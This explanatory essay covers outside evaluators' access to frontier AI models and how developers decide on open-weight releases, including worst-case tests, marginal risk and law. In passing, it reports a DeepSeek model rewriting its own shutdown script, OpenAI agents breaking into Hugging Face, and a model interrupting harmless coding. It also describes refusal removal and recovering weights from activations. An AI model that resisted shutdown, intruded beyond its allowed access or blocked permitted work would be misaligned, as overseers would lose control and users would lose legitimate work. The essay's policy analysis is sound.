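Developers worry most that a model will leak. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this as its example of accidental exposure. The leak is a strong argument against sending out copies of a model but a weaker one against outside testing, because researchers could have worked on Meta's servers without receiving the weights.

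Attackers could still steal an evaluator's login. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and that someone had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information either time, but an organisation that can log in to several companies' unreleased models will be an increasingly attractive target.

Trade secrets can leak through people as well as files. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how between them. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Casper and colleagues reply that developers already take a similar risk by regularly hiring one another's researchers. They also point to financial auditing, where contracts and US law impose confidentiality and restrict conflicts of interest. However, an auditor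 may see two rivals' secrets in the same month, while an engineer changes jobs only every few years. Separate teams for each company and waiting periods between assignments would reduce the risk.

Audits also take up the time of employees, who have to build the tools, explain the internal documents and watch for misuse. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, and using standard terms so that the parties don't negotiate everything from scratch. A company can reuse the tools it builds for one audit in the next, so later audits should take less time. They will still be a greater burden for a small developer than for a company with thousands of staff.

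A company that keeps the model on its own computers can probably manage most of these risks. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that companies will want to. Casper and colleagues point out that an audit can expose poor performance or careless risk management, which gives a developer a reason to limit access even when access would reveal no secrets.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside evaluators, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level below it. The last row contains invented examples of claims an evaluator might be able to support.

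| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Queries with the filters on or off; a helpful-only version; versions saved during training; the model's reasoning | Fine-tuning on any data; token probabilities; control of sampling; the filters' responses | Reading and changing activations; gradients; fine-tuning with a loss the evaluator chooses; direct tests of the filters |
| Information | Hidden instructions; dangerous topics covered in training; the safeguards and how well the filters perform | Sampling settings; how the company ran its own tests | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds |
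| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Very large jumps in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |
| Example claim | "Expert prompting didn't get the model to complete our hacking tasks, even without refusals" | "The model still failed after we trained it on correct solutions" | "It still failed when we suppressed its suspicion of being tested" |

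AL1 offers far more than an ordinary customer gets, although Charnock and colleagues call it "black-box". AL2 is probably the most useful step up, because it adds fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could provide AL2 now without serious security problems. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three labels four months later but changed some of what they cover. They place the model's hidden instructions and raw reasoning at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A company that promises "AL1 access" could therefore mean either version, so an auditor would do better to ask for a list of what the access includes.

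### What the standards ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Access can qualify as appropriate by following "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues match their three levels of access to these phrases, but warn that a company that meets one of these standards hasn't necessarily complied with the Code.

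The appendices are more specific. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, Appendix 3.2 covers getting a model to show its full abilities, and Appendix 3.3 requires tests of whether safeguards work when people try to get around them. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should receive the model's specification, hidden instructions, training data, test sets and earlier results, where appropriate to the risk and the method. Appendix 3.4 also contains the 20-business-day standard.

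None of these provisions clearly entitles an outsider to activations or gradients. The Code's Measure 3.5 requires access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning, but for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the costs and security risks are similar. Earlier access makes sense as policy, since a warning is more useful before release, but a company could reasonably read the Code differently.

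AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum conditions instead of defining levels of access. Evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends giving them, where relevant, the model's hidden instructions, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well. Like the argument for deeper audits, the standard ties access to the property being tested, but the parties still have to agree on what is sufficient.

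Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. Depending on the audit's purpose, this could mean access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use and management decisions, and interviews with staff. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, and are different from Charnock and colleagues' access levels.

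AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of leading models. They recommend AAL-2, which relies less on the company's own statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

They also want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. Developers often replace filters and hidden instructions after release, so a finding about the whole service could become outdated within days, while a finding about the weights would last until the developer retrained the model.

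### Access without a copy of the weights

A developer can let an auditor use a model's internals through a remote interface. The auditor sends an instruction, such as to record the activations for a certain text or to fine-tune a copy of the model, and the developer's servers carry it out. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

This is harder to secure than it sounds, because activations can reveal weights. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers $x$ by a square matrix $W$ to produce $y=Wx$, and the interface lets the auditor record both lists. A text of 4,096 tokens gives 4,096 such pairs. If the auditor puts them side by side as the columns of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, and the columns of $X$ are independent, then

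$$W = Y X^{-1}$$

The auditor has recovered about 16.8 million weights without permission to read any of them. The developer can prevent this by limiting how many activations leave its servers, or by returning only the result of an analysis, such as a classifier's accuracy. But those limits could block legitimate research, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

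Another arrangement gives auditors full access to a mock model and mock data. They write and debug their tests on these, and the developer then runs the tests on the real model. This protects the weights well, but the auditors can't follow up on an unexpected result without sending another request, and the developer sees every test in advance.

In a secure room on the developer's premises, auditors can use the real model directly but cannot take data out. Nuclear inspection is a precedent. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site work is slower to arrange and costs more, but it lets an auditor explore freely and talk to staff.

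A secure enclave is a part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer could load the weights into an enclave and the auditor could load the test questions, and only the agreed result would come out. This also protects the auditor, because the developer never sees the questions and so can't train the model on them.

Cryptographers offer another option, the zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment $c$, a short code that fixes the weights $\theta$ without disclosing them. If $T$ is a test and $s$ the score, the developer then proves that it knows weights for which

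$$\mathrm{Commit}(\theta)=c\quad\text{and}\quad T(\theta)=s$$

This would stop a company from inventing a score or quietly testing a different model. It wouldn't show that the test was good, or that customers are using the model with those weights.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that enclaves and cryptographic proofs must become more efficient on large computations before companies can use them reliably at scale. Current enclaves also need all parties to be online at once. For the next few audits, remote interfaces and secure rooms are the realistic choices.

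Hurel and colleagues led a taskforce on secure access at the think tank RUSI. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate the risks of each kind of access. The table shows some of their ratings. A dash means they gave no rating.

| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Harmful changes to the model | Getting past safeguards | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
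| Send queries | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Read internals | High | – | Medium | – |
| Change internals | Medium | High | High | High |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

A developer can give evaluators who need to change a model's internals a separate copy and delete it afterwards. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to make such changes the most dangerous kind of access, which would be true if evaluators worked on the same copy as customers. The controls they recommend include isolated fine-tuning, logs of each session and passwords that expire automatically.

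The ratings also include risks that exist without any audit. Sending queries is rated "high" for the risk of getting past safeguards, but any paying customer can already try that. The added risk comes from access that ordinary customers don't have, such as a helpful-only version of the model. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and base them partly on threats that nobody has yet seen in practice. Google's funding of the project doesn't discredit the findings, but Google is one of the companies that would have to grant the access.

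As of May 2026, no shared international standard existed for giving outsiders access to AI models, and each company and evaluator negotiated their own terms.

### What outsiders may see and publish

An auditor's right to see evidence does the public little good if the company can block the report. Imagine 100 companies, 20 of which have a serious safety problem. Half of those 20 and half of the other 80 hire an auditor who always finds such problems. If companies can block bad reports, the public sees 40 clean reports and hears nothing about the other 60 companies, including all 20 with a problem. If companies couldn't block reports, the public would also know which 10 audited companies had failed.

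Both access and publication rights have changed over the past year. For a 2025 review of a risk report, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but the companies decided what non-public information the public report could include.

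Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

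Redactions can still remove much of the evidence. For METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, published three weeks later, the company could redact any non-public information. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know which conclusions they can't fully check.

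*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

Gyges is right that METR lacks a supervisor's authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Anthropic can send METR away, which a bank can't do to its supervisors, and METR can't order Anthropic to delay a model. The staffing criticism may matter less over time, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But Gyges's "no" is too strong a verdict on the whole arrangement. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, and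 METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion, which gives Anthropic some reason to avoid one.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估* reports that the assessors may consult internal models, source code and training data. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

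The four pilots have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Both pilots exceed the Code's standard of 20 business days, since four months is about 85 business days and six weeks is about 30.

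Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems correct, because an employee can follow an unexpected lead into another team's work, while an assessor with an agreed scope may have to ask permission first.

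Other companies may follow. Anthropic notes that the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge alone doesn't determine what the auditors may see or publish. A company could meet it with an auditor who reads policy documents and reports only to the board, or with one who can fine-tune unreleased models and publish the results.

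### What researchers need

Auditors usually have to reach a verdict by a deadline, while researchers want results that other people can reproduce, perhaps years later. Researchers therefore need the same version of a model to remain available after the company has replaced it. Charnock and colleagues add that stable access lets outsiders repeat a company's published tests, which makes it harder for the company to report only its best runs.

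Commercial services change often, which makes studies of them hard to reproduce. A study of how often Fable 5 interrupted harmless coding in early June 2026 would have given a different answer if repeated in July, after Anthropic added a stricter filter. A researcher who knew only the model's name couldn't tell whether the weights, the filter or the hidden instructions had changed. Companies could help by giving each combination of the three a permanent label and keeping some older ones available for research.

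Companies could also give researchers deeper access to older models, because researchers don't have to finish before a release. A model that is two generations old reveals less to competitors, and an experiment on how refusal works doesn't usually need the newest one. Researchers couldn't use older models to study abilities that only the newest models have, and companies would still have to protect the weights of any model that can provide dangerous information.

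Researchers at AI companies have a large advantage over outside researchers in the meantime. Casper and colleagues warn that outsiders will struggle to develop better auditing methods if they can't work with model internals, and that this could bias what the public knows about AI. The arrangements of late 2026 narrow the gap for a few dozen evaluators at most. It has widened for everyone else because commercial services have withdrawn access to token probabilities, prefills and fine-tuning, partly to stop rivals from copying their models.

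Some researchers also risk losing their accounts, or being sued, for testing safeguards. To the company, someone studying jailbreaks looks much like someone using them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a legal safe harbour for people who test systems in good faith and follow established practices. They add that victims should still be able to hold someone liable if the testing causes harm. Hurel and colleagues propose similar protection, together with a duty to report a newly discovered dangerous ability to the developer within a set number of hours. These conditions seem reasonable as long as someone other than the developer decides what counts as good faith. A safe harbour would protect researchers when they use their existing access, but it wouldn't give them any more.

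Researchers who can't get a closed model's weights usually study open-weight models instead. They can keep the same version permanently, read every activation and share the exact files behind a result. Much of the evidence about unlearning, tamper resistance and the refusal direction comes from open-weight models. Some of it probably applies to closed models too, since attacks developed on open models have worked on closed ones.

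Researchers can't use open-weight models to study things that only the company has. For example, they can't learn from them how well Anthropic's filters work, whether OpenAI's monitoring covers its internal agents, or why a particular commercial model misbehaved. In July 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate misaligned behaviour after an incident, including the access this might require. Results from small open-weight models also may not hold for larger ones. Che and colleagues' results on unlearning all come from one small model, and nobody outside the leading companies can check whether those companies' largest models respond to tampering in the same way.

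## Deciding whether to release the weights

Nobody can take an open-weight model away from the people who study it. That makes it useful for research, and it also makes publishing the weights a serious decision. A common argument about how to decide goes like this:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back.
2. Other people can cheaply undo the safeguards in those weights.
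3. The developer should therefore judge a release by what the model could do after someone has modified it.
4. A release does harm only if it makes harmful things possible or easier than they already were.
5. The developer should therefore compare the modified model with what is already available, and publish only if the benefits outweigh the added harm.

The first premise is true. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible for this reason. A developer that wrongly withholds a model can correct the mistake by releasing it later, but it can't undo a release. This is a good reason to wait when better evidence is coming, but not to wait indefinitely.

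The second premise is well supported for refusals and tamper-resistant training. People can edit refusals out of the weights, and the think tank CFG reports hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the refusals removed. Tamper-resistant training has held up for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Filtering the training data has done better in biology, though not in every experiment.

Protections that run on the developer's servers don't come with the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them.

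The third step follows from these two premises, as long as the developer assumes an attacker with a limited budget.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Other developers had usually reported how often their released models refused harmful requests, which gives little evidence of what the models can do without refusals. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

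The researchers used reinforcement learning, first rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used a web browser to practise answering questions and finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They left out a third risk, AI that improves itself, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

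The open-weight models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The closed model was OpenAI's o3, and the biology tests used a helpful-only version of it. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In cybersecurity, the hacking practice made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses that the practice did not fix, such as managing time badly or giving up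 on a promising approach.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before it published the weights. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High capability, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

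This was a much better test than counting refusals, but it can't establish the worst case because the training sets were small and the model's tools were simple. Wallace and colleagues also didn't try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Two choices in the comparison bias the results in opposite directions. The team didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them than it was. But they also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that the public couldn't use, treating it as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into harmless pieces. If o3's safeguards worked well, gpt-oss gave attackers more new help than the comparison suggests.

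The result may also become outdated. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that training on a stronger model's harmless answers can add dangerous ability to an existing open-weight model. An attacker today may therefore be able to make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI could in 2025. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm may follow. It recommends testing again after material changes to a model's training, tools or form of release. Developers can use later tests to warn people about a published model, but they can't recall its weights.

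### Who else has tested

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a similar test on its Inkling models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. The company says its fine-tuning was meant to bring out worst-case abilities, but the training it describes only removed refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained its model to be more capable. That extra step may matter less than it seems to, because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser.

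On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy of testing every model without the service's guardrails before releasing it. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Removing the guardrails is a weaker test than fine-tuning the model for harm. A day later, 观察者网 noticed that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website, so the policy's status is unclear.

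Tests like these are still unusual. Antipov's (2026) article about Chinese developers, *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, reports that only 9 of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch.

Governments have tested some of the leading open models themselves. In July, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of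 the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the frontier, which is true of its abilities. But they had switched off the American models' safeguards, which attackers normally face. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. For a decision about publishing weights, the more relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, which reached only step 11. Kimi K3 clearly raised the level of hacking help that anyone could download.

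In October, the research organisation Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a newer open model, on Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Marginal risk

The fourth premise depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. Let $B$ be everything attackers can already use, including other models, search engines and textbooks. Let $m$ be the new model, together with any modified version an attacker could afford to make, and let $H$ be the harm we expect in a year. The marginal risk is

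$$\Delta(m\mid B)=H(B\cup\{m\})-H(B)$$

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Half a percent would succeed without AI, 1 percent with existing open models, and 1.2 percent with the new model. Releasing the new model would raise the number of successful attacks from 10 to 12, so the marginal risk is 2 attacks a year. Comparing the new model with a world without AI would give an increase of 7, but that includes 5 attacks that existing open models already make possible.

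A model can also add risk without being more capable. If the new model is so easy to use that 500 more people try the attack, then 18 attacks succeed instead of 10, and the marginal risk is 8. Thinking Machines therefore also asked whether Inkling made existing dangerous abilities easier to use. Marginal risk can be negative if defenders gain more from a model than attackers do.

Nobody can measure $H$ well. Developers compare test scores instead, but nobody knows how many extra attacks a 3-point gain on a biology test would cause. A claim that a release has "small marginal risk" is therefore partly a judgment, usually made by the company that wants to release the weights.

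### When each release raises the baseline

After a release, the new model becomes part of what attackers already have, and the next developer compares its own model with that higher baseline. If $B_0$ is the original baseline and $B_i$ the baseline after release $i$, the marginal risks add up to the whole increase:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta(m_i\mid B_{i-1})=H(B_n)-H(B_0)$$

In the example, ten releases that each add 2 attacks a year would raise the total from 10 to 30, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own release changed little. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

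An absolute limit is the best answer to the problem. OpenAI's question about High capability works this way, because the answer doesn't depend on what other companies have published. DeepSeek's policy combines a limit with a comparison. It sorts models into three levels in each area of risk:

| Level | How the model compares | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
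| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, below the leading models overall | Further analysis against fixed red lines, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading models overall | The same approval, and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

Any model more capable than existing open-weight models must therefore pass an absolute test. An L1 model could still add risk by being cheaper or easier to use. 刘 (2026) also points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's committee is mostly its own staff, and it records the safety margin internally.

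Another reply is that holding a model back achieves nothing because somebody else will soon publish a similar one. This is convincing for a company if a stronger model has already been released, but not for the company in the lead. If every leading developer justifies its releases this way, the baseline of publicly available capability keeps rising and nobody takes responsibility for it.

Defences may also improve enough to offset each release, most plausibly in cybersecurity, where a software update can protect millions of people. But the Firefox result shows that defenders may have little time, because the published fix helped the model build the attack. Biological defences, such as vaccines, usually take much longer than a software update.

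The argument for releasing a model's weights because it adds little risk beyond models already released holds up if it is combined with an absolute limit on risk. Without that limit, the same comparison could justify a long series of small increases in risk that nobody would have approved as a single step.

### How far behind open models are

A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may later appear in one that anyone can download. Defenders can use the time between the two to prepare. Epoch AI tracks this gap with an index of many tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a similar method to hacking. CAISI and the UK's AISI have published their own estimates.

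| Source | When | What it measured | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3's hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

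How far behind an open model appears to be depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro 8 months behind overall, while AISI put the same model 5 months behind on its hacking tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models for the public tests, or the training data may have included the answers.

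These estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since narrowed, but Epoch's estimate of the overall gap grew slightly. Four to eight months is a reasonable summary for late 2026. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so American companies couldn't do much to lengthen the gap by keeping their own weights private.

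### What people gain from open weights

In July 2026, technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM signed a letter supporting open-weight models. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed by early August. Some signatories have an obvious interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run these models. Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, also opposes blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Open-weight models have real benefits, but some of these can be achieved without publishing the weights.

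Thinking Machines points out that studying open weights showed researchers how shallow refusal is. A company could have let them run the same experiments on its servers, but it could also have withdrawn the model or blocked a study likely to embarrass the company.

Privacy is a stronger reason for publishing weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to anyone. If it used a hosted model, it would have to trust the hosting company's promises about the data. Secure enclaves might eventually offer similar protection on somebody else's computers.

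Open-weight models can also help defenders. *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that investigators used a Chinese open-weight model for the forensic work after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua calls the role of such models irreplaceable. That goes too far, because a company could give vetted defenders a hosted model with fewer filters. But defenders do need the weights if they work on a network with no internet connection, or if no company will approve them.

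Open weights increase competition because several companies can host the same model and undercut one another. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* lists a price of \$4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and \$50 for Claude Fable 5, though Fable 5 is more capable. Open weights also let smaller companies build products they couldn't afford to develop from scratch. Xinhua gives the example of Harvey, an American legal technology company, which built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. Hosted fine-tuning could support a similar product, but the host would set the price and could shut down the service, as OpenAI is doing.

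Almost by definition, users need a model's weights to avoid depending on a few companies. A business with its own copy of a model can keep operating during a dispute like the one that led to Fable 5's suspension.

Privacy, price competition and independence therefore depend most on published weights, but they seldom require the newest model. A hospital that wants to summarise its records privately can probably do so with a year-old model.

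### Choices between open and closed

A developer can give people some of these benefits without publishing everything at once, though the options preserve different guarantees. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release tiers based on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a few hosted users, then widening access to the public and possibly releasing the weights eventually.

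| Choice | Guarantees that can still hold |
| --- | --- |
| Hosted model, text only | Refusals and unlearning against people who only write prompts; filters, bans and watermarks; the company can repair or withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Filters, logs, bans and withdrawal, but not refusals or most unlearning |
| Hosted internals for vetted users | All the text-only guarantees for the public; identity checks, contracts, logs and withdrawal for the vetted users |
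| Publishing a filtered model | The absence of some knowledge, until somebody supplies it |
| Publishing after a delay | All the hosted guarantees until publication, then only what is hard to remove from the weights |

Staged release lets a company learn from each step, but monitored use gives only limited evidence about open weights. If people rarely misuse a hosted model, that may be because of its filters and refusals, and publishing the weights removes both. A company that releases in stages still needs a worst-case test before the final stage. Thinking Machines says it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

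The company also argues that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness, including control over the data, the loss and the training process. It sells such a service, called Tinker. The claim is plausible for customers who want to adapt a model, but much less so for those who want privacy or independence.

Access for vetted users works well when a small group can protect many others. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could fix software flaws before the public had a model with similar abilities. But somebody has to choose the group. A large software company is easy to vet, while a volunteer who maintains important free software may never get an invitation.

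Tencent filtered the training data for Hy4, a model it launched in November (Reuters, *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), the company left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, but trained Hy4 to find and repair software flaws. It plans to publish the weights later with a safety report. However, defensive and offensive knowledge overlap in computer security, and mild filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data was not cut this way.

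Delaying the release is the simplest option, and it keeps most of the benefits for people who don't need the newest model. If defenders fix a fifth of the remaining software flaws each month, a six-month delay leaves about a quarter of them unfixed. But the delay only helps if defenders have a model good enough to find the flaws, and if no competitor publishes a similar one in the meantime. For a capable model, the best plan is probably to give defenders hosted access during the delay, then run a new worst-case test before publishing the weights.

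### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to a model with public weights and a free, open-source licence, unless it poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, even if they publish the weights. The Act doesn't forbid them from publishing the weights, but if they do, they can't rely on filters to control the risks of copies that other people run.

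The EU's Code of Practice also contains a form of marginal-risk reasoning. A sample framework by METR (2025), which shows how a company might follow the Code, requires strong security for unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model. This makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one they can download for free. Under this rule, each stronger open release reduces the number of private models that companies must protect.

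The United States had no general ban on open weights as of November 2026, when Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, has instead proposed a legal safe harbour for American developers of open-weight models. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires developers of the largest models to publish information about each new model when they release it. Those with more than \$500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. These duties apply to both open and closed models.

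The US government could also use export controls, as it did with Fable 5. An order barring foreigners from a model would in effect prevent its developer from publishing the weights, but it would not affect existing copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still help if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

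China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. A company that runs a chatbot there has duties concerning its content and often has to register the service, but the rules don't directly regulate publishing weights. In July, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. According to tech360.tv, a standards body linked to China's internet regulator has warned that open-sourcing makes flaws harder to repair and helps criminals train malicious models. The warning is guidance and doesn't prohibit publishing a model.
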